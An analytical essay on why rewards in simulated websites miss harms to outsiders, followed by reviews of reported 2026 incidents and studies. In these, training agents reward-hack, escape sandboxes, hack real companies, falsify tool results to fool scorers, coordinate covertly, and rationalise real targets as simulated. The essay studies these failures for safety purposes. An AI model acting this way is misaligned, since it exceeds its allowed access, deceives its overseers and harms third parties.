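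Suppose one feature, say the host's loss, has the same total c whatever the agent does in M (on the lodging clone, c is zero). If its true weight is w_z, the factor exp(β w_z c) appears in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so it cancels. If the prior also treats w_z as independent of the other weights, seeing the reward leaves the belief about w_z unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to any feature leaves the agent's conclusions unchanged.

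In the lodging example, suppose an agent gives a 50 percent chance that the designer doesn't care about hosts' losses and a 50 percent chance that she weighs them in full. Each cancellation then has an expected cost of 0.3, in units of a $50 success. The designer can write either the simple check, which leads to policy B, or a check with a penalty for cancellations, which leads to policy A. On the clone no host loses anything, so B is worth 0.96 to her and A is worth 0.90 under both hypotheses. With β = 1, the chance that she writes the simple check is 0.515 whether or not she cares about hosts. Seeing that check therefore leaves the agent's belief that she cares at 0.515 × 0.5 / (0.515 × 0.5 + 0.515 × 0.5) = 50 percent.

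If the environment had included the hosts' losses, the designer's choice would have been evidence of whether she cares. A designer who cares would value B at 0.96 − 1.5 = −0.54 and write the simple check with probability 0.19, while one who doesn't would write it with probability 0.515. The agent's belief that she cares would fall from 50 to about 27 percent if it saw the simple check, and rise to 62.5 percent if it saw the penalised check.

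The conclusion assumes that designers judge a reward only by the behaviour it produces in the training environment. A real designer might add a penalty for cancellations because she has dealt with angry hosts, even though the clone contains none, and the formula would not count that penalty as evidence of what she wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper on the same method, notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards a designer can write. For example, a designer may care about people who aren't in the clone's tables, but a scoring program for the clone can use only those tables.

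More environments help if the missing feature varies in at least one of them. In the method of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the agent combines them as independent evidence about her values. A hundred cloned shops without hosts or bystanders would provide no evidence about either. Features that a simulator does include can also stay constant. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes the tasks in REAL as fixed single instances, with no systematic variation in the sites' appearance or starting data.

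Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. Their agent sampled possible true rewards from its updated beliefs and chose the route with the best worst-case score across them. It usually avoided the lava, while an agent that took the reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the agent had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no indicator for lava. The method still helped, though much less when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted cells into the known terrains.

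The worst-case rule made the agent avoid unfamiliar good things as well, such as a pot of gold. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and that the agent's prior includes something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method only on simple navigation.

On the lodging task, an agent of this kind could choose A without a worst-case rule. B gains the user $3 and costs hosts $75, so an agent that maximised expected value would choose A if it thought there was more than a 4 percent chance that the designer cares about hosts. It would have to know that cancellations cost hosts money, which a language model may have learned from ordinary text. But agents are usually trained to maximise the reward as given, without inferring anything about what the designer wants. This training moves the agent to B, even though the reward contains no evidence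 that the designer is indifferent to hosts.

### How far a score can be from the truth

A policy's value in a nearly accurate simulator should be close to its value in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a precise version of this, the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They needed it to show how far plans can be trusted when an algorithm makes them in a model it has learned from experience. The lemma compares two environments with the same states. The average reward in each state may differ by at most α between them, and so may the probability of moving from one state to another after any action. If α is small enough, every policy the lemma covers has a value in the model within ε of its value in the real environment. This requirement is strict, because α must shrink with the square of the ratio of ε to the product of the number of states, the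 number of steps and the largest possible return. Kearns and Singh also assume that rewards have a known upper limit and that the agent can observe the full state.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it in a form that is easier to use:

error in value ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The discount factor γ makes each reward count slightly less than the one a step earlier. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. ε_R is the simulator's largest error in reward per step, and ε_T measures how much probability the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If the simulator gets every transition right (ε_T = 0) and its reward is never off by more than 0.05 per step (ε_R ≤ 0.05), the error in value is at most 0.05 × 100 = 5. A policy with a simulated value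 of 80 is then guaranteed a real value between 75 and 85.

Errors in transitions add up faster. Garg and colleagues' website copies are deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the real site goes to an error page on one step in 200 and the copy never does. Half a percent of the probability is then in the wrong place, so ε_T = 0.01 and the second term is 49.5. Lobel and Parr show that the old formula overstates the problem because it counts the same misplaced probability repeatedly. They prove a sharper bound by tracking how much the two environments still overlap after each step. It gives 33 points in this case, and for ε_T = 0.1 it gives 83 where the old formula gives 495. No better bound is possible under the same assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites that result to argue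 that progress must come from better ways of training simulators rather than from sharper analysis of the error.

The lemma assumes that both environments have the same states, which is false when the simulator omits z. This can be fixed by considering a second version of the simulator that includes z, where z changes exactly as it does in reality but has no effect on the reward. As long as z doesn't affect how x changes, every policy earns the same reward in this version as in the original simulator. The lemma then applies, with ε_T = 0 and ε_R equal to the largest harm per step that the real reward would count. If the agent can do a harm worth 10 per step that the simulator doesn't represent, the bound is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, while the simulator's own values run from 0 to 100. A simulated value of 80 would then be compatible with a real value of −920. Lobel and Parr's sharper formula doesn't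 help, because it assumes that real rewards also lie between 0 and 1. The bound is still correct, but it is too loose to be useful to an evaluator. Making it informative would require knowing the size of the worst unmodelled harm, which can't be learned from the simulator.

Training makes the problem worse because ε_R is the largest error over all states and policies, while evaluators usually measure errors on ordinary behaviour. Policy A has a value of 0.90 both in the simulator and in reality. Policy B has a value of 0.96 in the simulator and −0.54 in reality, an error of 1.5. Anyone who checked the clone only against agents that behave like A would conclude it is accurate. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in a simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, since the simulator can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. In the lodging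 example, all of the error is in the chosen policy, B, and the shortfall is 0.90 − (−0.54) = 1.44.

Kearns and Singh's algorithm marks the limits of its model, which a cloned website doesn't do. It treats a state as known only after enough visits, and merges all the others into one extra state with a reward of 0 that the agent can't leave. Because no reward is negative, a plan's value in the model never exceeds what the plan could earn in reality. Kearns and Singh note that adding a large enough constant to every reward makes them all nonnegative, but someone would have to know the worst possible outcome to choose the constant. When an agent cancels a reservation on a cloned website, the clone reports an ordinary successful cancellation, and neither the agent nor the scorer gets any sign that a real cancellation would have effects beyond the database.

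### The gap in four parts

Robotics researchers have studied for years how policies trained in simulation fail on real machines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the robotics framework to agents built on language models. They define a policy's sim-to-real gap as its score in the simulator minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. They trace the gap to four parts of the standard description of an environment: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and what earns reward.

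Their worked example concerns what the model observes. Tests of tool use mostly contain English requests, and models that receive requests in other languages often choose the right tool but fill in its settings in the user's language, which the tool can't process. They quote a study of several models in which GPT-5's error rate rises from 13.5 percent in English to 28.5 percent in Chinese, and the open model Qwen3-Next's rises from 5.5 to 46.5 percent.

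The table below lists the paper's examples for each part. The last column is an attempt to fit in bystanders and the law, which the paper never mentions.

| Part | Examples from Liu and colleagues | Where a host or a law could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, other languages, irrelevant text | A host's complaint; a notice that forbids automated bookings |
| Action | Similar tools, or tools with the same name | A button that the agent can press but may not |
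| Transition | Time-outs, partial failures, incomplete replies | A host who withdraws a listing; a platform that closes the account |
| Reward | Waiting time, running costs, hidden fees | A host's lost income; damages or a fine |

The framework has room for all of these, and Liu and colleagues come closest in saying that a simulated reward may miss the real objective because of "incomplete task modeling". But all the losses they list under reward fall on whoever runs the agent. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests agents under the same four headings, and its reward part covers misleading descriptions that push an agent towards the wrong tool. Liu and colleagues report that disturbances of this kind cause the largest drops in performance, but a drop in task performance is not the same as a loss to a third party.

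The gap also depends on which measure the evaluator chooses. If policy B also succeeds 96 percent of the time on the real site, its gap in success rate is zero, and B looks ready for use. But its gap in net value, including the hosts, is $48 − (−$27) = $75. An evaluator who uses the four-part framework with task success as the measure will learn whether an agent can cope with Chinese requests and broken connections, but not what it does to hosts, however carefully each part is tested.

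Domain randomisation, the standard remedy, has a similar limit. It varies the simulator's settings during training, such as friction and lighting for a robot, so that reality is less likely to fall outside the range the policy has practised on. *AgentRobustBench* does this for tool use by adding disturbances to the training episodes. On the lodging clone, a builder could randomise prices, page layouts and error messages, but these are all parts of x, and randomisation cannot vary anything the simulator leaves out.

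Another remedy Liu and colleagues discuss is action shielding, which could enforce rules without a reward. A separate program checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that break a rule, such as making a second reservation while the first is open. Somebody still has to think of the rule, but the program doesn't need a simulated host and can also work in the real environment.

### What the reward does teach

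None of these arguments applies to skills that depend only on x. An agent rewarded for booking the right room learns to read calendars, use filters and notice when a form has failed. These skills are useful wherever the real site resembles the copy. Pandya and colleagues' gains on live websites after training in detailed copies support this, as does the *WebHarbor* team's result with a small model trained only on copies.

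How much of a skill carries over to real websites has to be measured outside the simulator. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tests agents on tedious web tasks, such as collecting large amounts of information, using the simulated sites of *WebArena*. The paper argues that general navigation needs testing on real websites, but that these chores are hard to score there because product listings and review counts keep changing. A good score shows that an agent can collect the information on a simulated site, but the score alone doesn't show how well it would do the same chore on a live one.

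Rules can also be part of x, as CoreCraft's refund policy is, and training then rewards compliance as far as the scoring can detect it. A builder can add a limit on reservations to the lodging clone, and the agent will learn to respect it there. Whether the agent then shows restraint where nobody wrote a rule depends on how the model generalises, and its score on the clone would be the same either way.

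The record of an episode often contains more than the reward uses. The clone can't represent a host's loss, but a log of the agent's actions would show six reservations and five cancellations. An evaluator who asks real hosts what a cancellation costs them can multiply that amount by five and get the $75 without simulating any hosts. This works when the harmful action leaves a trace in x and someone thinks to look for it. The hosts' estimate can be rough. For policy B, it is enough to know that the cost is well above 60 cents.

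## What agents do in situations the training reward never covered

Some choices that an agent faces in deployment never come up on the lodging clone. For example, a real lodging site might display a notice that forbids automated bookings, and the agent must then stop, ask the user or carry on. If no training environment contained such a notice, no reward has favoured any of these responses over the others.

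### Four sources of conduct

One possible source of this behaviour is human text. A model first learns to predict a large body of writing in which people keep promises, bend rules and make excuses. If its behaviour comes from that writing, the model should act much as people do in similar situations, even before reinforcement learning begins. Traits that go together in the writing should also go together in the model, so teaching it one form of cheating might make it less honest elsewhere.

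Developers also train models in values, separately from any task, for example with written principles or a penalty for harmful behaviour. Behaviour that comes from this training should be much the same in a browser, a mailbox and a command line, and a copy of the model trained without it should behave worse.

A model can also pick up habits that a training environment rewarded by accident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned its reward in a game by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Such a habit should be rare at first, become more common during training, and appear mostly in situations like those where it was rewarded.

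Finally, an agent's behavior may depend on its instructions at deployment. An agent usually works under a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before the user's request, and inside a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If these determine its behavior, changing them should change the behavior immediately, without any change to the model's weights.

These explanations can all be partly right about the same act, but they call for different remedies. For instance, closing a loophole in an environment doesn't remove a habit the agent learned from text.

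### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 700 agents took part and coordinated on an improvised message board. About 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

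Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to get information about the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that the attack was a permitted part of the task, so this case differs from one in which an agent mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Their remit did not include investigating how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI took up that question in its August 2026 technical report on the incident. Its researchers, who now knew what to look for, searched the models' actions, final answers and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) in millions of episodes from past training and evaluation runs.

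They found that cheating had risen over the training runs behind the incident. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, which OpenAI concedes can be hard to tell from welcome resourcefulness. Some agents went further. One, which had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read, got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the page had no control for the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed its clock, which also earned a reward.

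OpenAI measured the rate of this out-of-bounds probing over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, and the rate rose. Agents probed most when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In May, for example, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files behind web links, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

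The message board may have a different origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare training episodes, agents without that tool left notes in shared storage, where other agents found them and replied. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents began doing this by generalising from the official tool, which would mean that a behaviour its developers rewarded on purpose spread to situations they did not have in mind.

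### How impossible tasks teach cheating

An agent learns nothing from an impossible task as long as every attempt fails. If it cheats on one attempt and succeeds, the update favours that attempt over the honest ones that failed. On a task that can be solved honestly, honest attempts can succeed too, so the update can also favour them.

Suppose probing the environment succeeds on an impossible task half the time. Each idealised update with a step size of 1 then multiplies the ratio of probing to honest work by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Ten updates multiply it by about 148.

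The agents' conduct in July fits this pattern. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI.

Time may explain some of that gap. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working after others have finished, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Some of the 198 tasks that no model has solved may also be possible but very hard. However, Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of its programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the number unsolved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have at some point got correct answers to impossible tasks by other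 means.

### Reading the record without a control group

OpenAI's review establishes that agents probed their environments during training, that some earned rewards by doing so, and that the rate of probing rose before the incident. It does not establish how much of the rise those rewards caused. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have noticed more openings, and the mix of tasks may have changed, with more broken ones later in the run. Either change could have raised the rate even if probing had never earned a reward.

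Separating these causes would take a second training run from the same starting point, with the broken tasks removed or the cheats scored as failures. Both models would attempt new tasks that have no honest solution. If they probed equally often, the accidental rewards would not be the cause. OpenAI does not describe running this comparison.

The method also depends on how openly a model reasons. In earlier work on monitoring chains of thought, OpenAI found that models often state in their reasoning that they mean to cheat, but can learn to hide this if developers train directly on the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the models that graded episodes could see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. If this was true of the runs behind the incident, the measured rates could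 be too low. A change in how openly the model reasoned could also produce a trend in those rates on its own.

### The same test with production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt of its coding product, Codex, the rate could fall below 1 percent of its level under the lightweight prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

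This is better evidence about instructions than the review is about accidental rewards, because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the effect. The word "can" suggests that the drop may be smaller in some conditions. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. The production set-up may work partly because it resembles the conditions in which the model learned restraint. If so, values training deserves some of the credit.

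After a reduction of this size, some agents would still go out of bounds when many run at once. If one agent in ten did so under the plain prompt, one in 1,000 would under the production prompt, or about 20 in a test with 20,000 agents.

Instructions about the task had much less effect in July. Wijk and colleagues report that the ExploitGym instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours, agents had found a forbidden way to produce correct answers. They believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify such answers, so they looked for ways to make the answers appear legitimate. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained tool results that agents had falsified in small experiments. OpenAI's scorer did not actually read the records.

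OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task "metagaming". Højmark and colleagues measure how far metagaming drives a model's behaviour by instilling contrasting beliefs in the model and comparing its behaviour under each. This avoids relying on the model's written reasoning, since a model may produce the right output for the wrong reason.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

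A model is reward hacking when it earns a reward without doing the task as intended. If this habit stayed within coding tasks, it would mainly be a nuisance to the developer. The greater worry is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated settings.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom, who reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute, describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team first told a model about three ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the system prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as articles and research papers, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. The model then practised in Anthropic's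 own coding environments, where the cheats worked, and took six tests of misconduct.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the outcome of the Anthropic study as strong and consistent misconduct across all the tests. For example, the model cooperated with malicious users and carried out sabotage. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and using an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The documents alone did not increase misconduct, so the change came with the reinforcement learning.

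Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. As a control, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, the models learned to cheat anyway. Misconduct was less consistent than in Anthropic's study. Average misconduct scores in the most affected runs were 4.0 to 6.4 percent when the prompt described the cheats, and 5.7 to 12.8 percent when the models learned about them from documents.

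One test produced much of that misconduct. The model plays an assistant at a trading firm that will expand its AI trading if one more human colleague breaks the rules, and the model can invent a violation. In one run, the smallest model framed the colleague in 65 percent of attempts but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of a standard set of general questions. The same model also drifted towards misconduct in its control run, so the cheating may account for only part of the increase.

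Golechha and colleagues also noticed that some models cheated while their written reasoning worked through the problem honestly. This happened more often when training penalized moving far from the starting model, though they compared only a few runs. A review like OpenAI's would tend to miss this kind of cheating.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a varied set of environments, almost all of them for software work. They told the models nothing about cheats, but both discovered cheats on their own. This behavior carried over only partly to new settings. In some, including a chess test, the trained models tried to cheat much more often than the untrained ones. In others, they tried the first trick they thought of and stopped, or misjudged what would earn a reward.

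Other misconduct hardly appeared. Yudelson and Ivanov measured scores of about zero on Anthropic's six tests before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one test both times. They then tried to provoke other misconduct by adding a prompt partway through training that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The models cheated less for a while and then returned to it, without mentioning the prompt in the transcripts the researchers read. Other misconduct stayed near zero. Training can therefore teach a model to ignore an instruction it obeyed at first, so a system prompt may not contain a habit that training keeps rewarding.

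### Why the results differ

The two models in the RL-only study can become broadly misaligned, and did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples of insecure code. One explanation the researchers offer is that documents or prompts about cheating give a model the concept of "reward hacking", which it may link with a malicious character. A model that finds cheats by itself may learn only a collection of tricks.

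Yudelson and Ivanov also suggest that a few easily memorised cheats might lead a model to see itself as a cheater, while many different ones might not. Golechha and colleagues guess the opposite, that more variety would produce more misconduct by forcing the model to learn a general rule. Neither team tested its guess. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their training may have been too weak. A researcher commenting on their post recalled several private attempts to produce misalignment through reward hacking that failed and went unpublished, so published successes may make the effect look more reliable than it is.

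Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested how much a model's idea of cheating affects its misconduct. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that honest solutions would fail. Their misconduct score is the average of ten measures, and higher is worse. The five runs in which the model learned to cheat with no intervention scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In another five runs, a prompt during training described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models trained on a version with the loopholes closed.

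So the model could learn to cheat for the same reward and behave quite differently elsewhere, depending on how the training prompt described the cheating. This suggests that the difference comes from associations the model already had. Jose and Stastny presume that these come from its pretraining text, in which cheating and broader wrongdoing go together.

They also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even in debates, but after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. The model's stated attitude did not reliably predict how it would generalise. Creating a new association was easier. When documents linked reward hackers with a particular style of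 moral reasoning, the model adopted that style once it learned to cheat.

These results come from one model and one environment. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts on their smallest model.

| Study | Models | Environments | How the model learned of cheats | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Anthropic's own coding environments, three cheats | Prompt or invented documents | Consistent across six tests |
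| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Programming contest problems, three cheats | Prompt, documents or both | Uneven across models and tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Varied, mostly software, many cheats | Its own discovery | About zero |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 103 coding problems with incorrect tests | Prompt, or prompt and documents | Raised, but not when the prompt permitted cheating |

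### Signs of restraint

The agents in the July incident often noted that their actions were out of bounds, and a few held back. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Another had a key that let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and did neither, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data and asked the other agents for consent. It dropped the idea after one of them vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

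Among about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

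Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, though this could only lower their own scores. They may have learned this from training with the collaboration tool or from human writing about loyalty to a group. The records don't show which. They also don't show whether the agent that objected to the email learned to do so from ordinary text or from values training.

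Results from values training itself are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two older models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written specification against scheming before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. Values taught through documents may be less durable. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), who found that the benefits often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests.

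### Which source explains which conduct

Accidental reward is the best-supported explanation for cheating and probing on blocked tasks. In the experiments on open models, cheating became frequent after training that rewarded it. OpenAI's rising rates fit that result, though its review had no control. Agents should cheat and probe mostly in situations that resemble training, such as when a tool is missing or a test keeps failing. The RL-only study gives some reason to expect this behavior to weaken in less familiar settings.

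The training reward alone does not explain serious misconduct in other situations, such as framing a colleague. The effect of the inoculation prompt suggests that associations learned from human text influence whether a model that learns to cheat also misbehaves in other ways. But the evidence is too mixed to predict what a particular model will do.

Values training is the most likely source of restraint that developers can deliberately strengthen, although in the July incident agents overrode their scruples when a task was impossible and others were taking part. Deployment instructions strongly affect how often a model shows an existing habit, but they offer no protection when someone runs the same model without them, as OpenAI did in July.

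The needless reservations on the lodging clone are a harder case. The tests in these studies look for blackmail, sabotage and deceit, and people probably write far less about the harm in reserving six rooms and cancelling five. Neither human text nor general values training would then give an agent much reason to avoid it, so little would stop training on the clone from teaching the habit. The simplest remedy might be a line in the system prompt that forbids reservations the user does not intend to keep, unless the agent has already trained in an environment that rewarded it for breaking such a line.

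## When an agent takes a real system for a simulated one

Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that they were out of bounds. An agent can also harm outsiders while maintaining that no outsiders are involved. Suppose a developer tells an agent that it is practising on the lodging clone, but has connected it to the live site by mistake. Each of the agent's six reservations then takes a real room off the market. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had worked under a similar false description in security tests.

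### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text, the flag. Anthropic had written in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where the model could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. They also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released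 products.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its fictional target and found a real company of the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. It went to great lengths to open an account there, even looking for money to pay for a phone number. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and thought the year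 2026 on the systems' clocks must be staged. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used the firm's credentials to get further into the firm's systems. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

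The model that stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic saw this as a reason for "cautious optimism" but warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison.

### What the replays showed

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a more troubling account. It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, found in records the July search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, so it could no longer solve the task. It tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going, and it tried seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to get the flag and took over a stranger's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs, and found no other case as serious.

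| Model | What it made of its targets | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of a machine and read one person's private data | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Ran malicious code on 15 systems and entered a firm's database | The session timed out while it prepared another package |
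| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, then a real company | Broke in, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | It stopped |

To find out what led to the first three, Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the records, often after editing what they had just seen, and counted how often they took the harmful step again. Language models graded most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. A replay also starts from what the model had already done, which may push it to continue.

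The research model's decision to stop was mostly luck. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would still have been attacking after 100 actions in 57 percent of cases (0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real.

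Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. Fresh copies of the model, shown each output from its run separately and without the history, judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent. Just after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers to a follow-up question that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later, the figure was around 15 percent.

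In one set of replays, clearer signs that the system was real raised the share in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it left the sandbox in about 45 percent of replays either way. When a tool's output stated plainly that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

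Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and a record showing that the business was several years old did not change its behaviour, but messages about permission did. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unedited replays, in about 23 percent after the researchers added a notice from the site forbidding access, and in none after they added a note from the operator. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes three times in four, but when asked who had given it, it admitted every time that nobody had.

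A working way to give up might have prevented two of the four incidents. The early version of Opus 4.6 had asked to stop before it accessed anyone else's machine. In replays where Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

### Whose failure it was

In its July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this reading, since the company had misinformed the models, none of them pursued a goal of its own, and nobody outside would have been harmed if the connection had been closed as intended. But Anthropic also faulted Mythos 5 regardless of what it believed, because a human participant going to the same lengths would have realized that this was no longer an exercise.

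By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The September assessment names these as biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, because that claim relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Automated oversight has the same weakness. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor concluded that no real harm was taking place because Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation.

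The operational and alignment readings are both true, but they predict different things. If the open connection were the whole explanation, better isolation would solve the problem, and the same models would behave well wherever someone correctly described their situation to them. A separate test in July, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, counts against this. According to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic judged this to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

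A third reading is that the models learned in their training environments to treat any system they could reach as part of the task. In a sandbox, it almost always is. An agent that stops at a realistic detail will score 0, when it might have scored 1 by carrying on. This habit would explain why Opus 4.7 treated a company as a legitimate target because the company was reachable from the exercise network. It would also explain why the early Opus 4.6 behaved much like the others without ever describing its surroundings as simulated. Belief in a simulation would be one way of justifying the shared habit.

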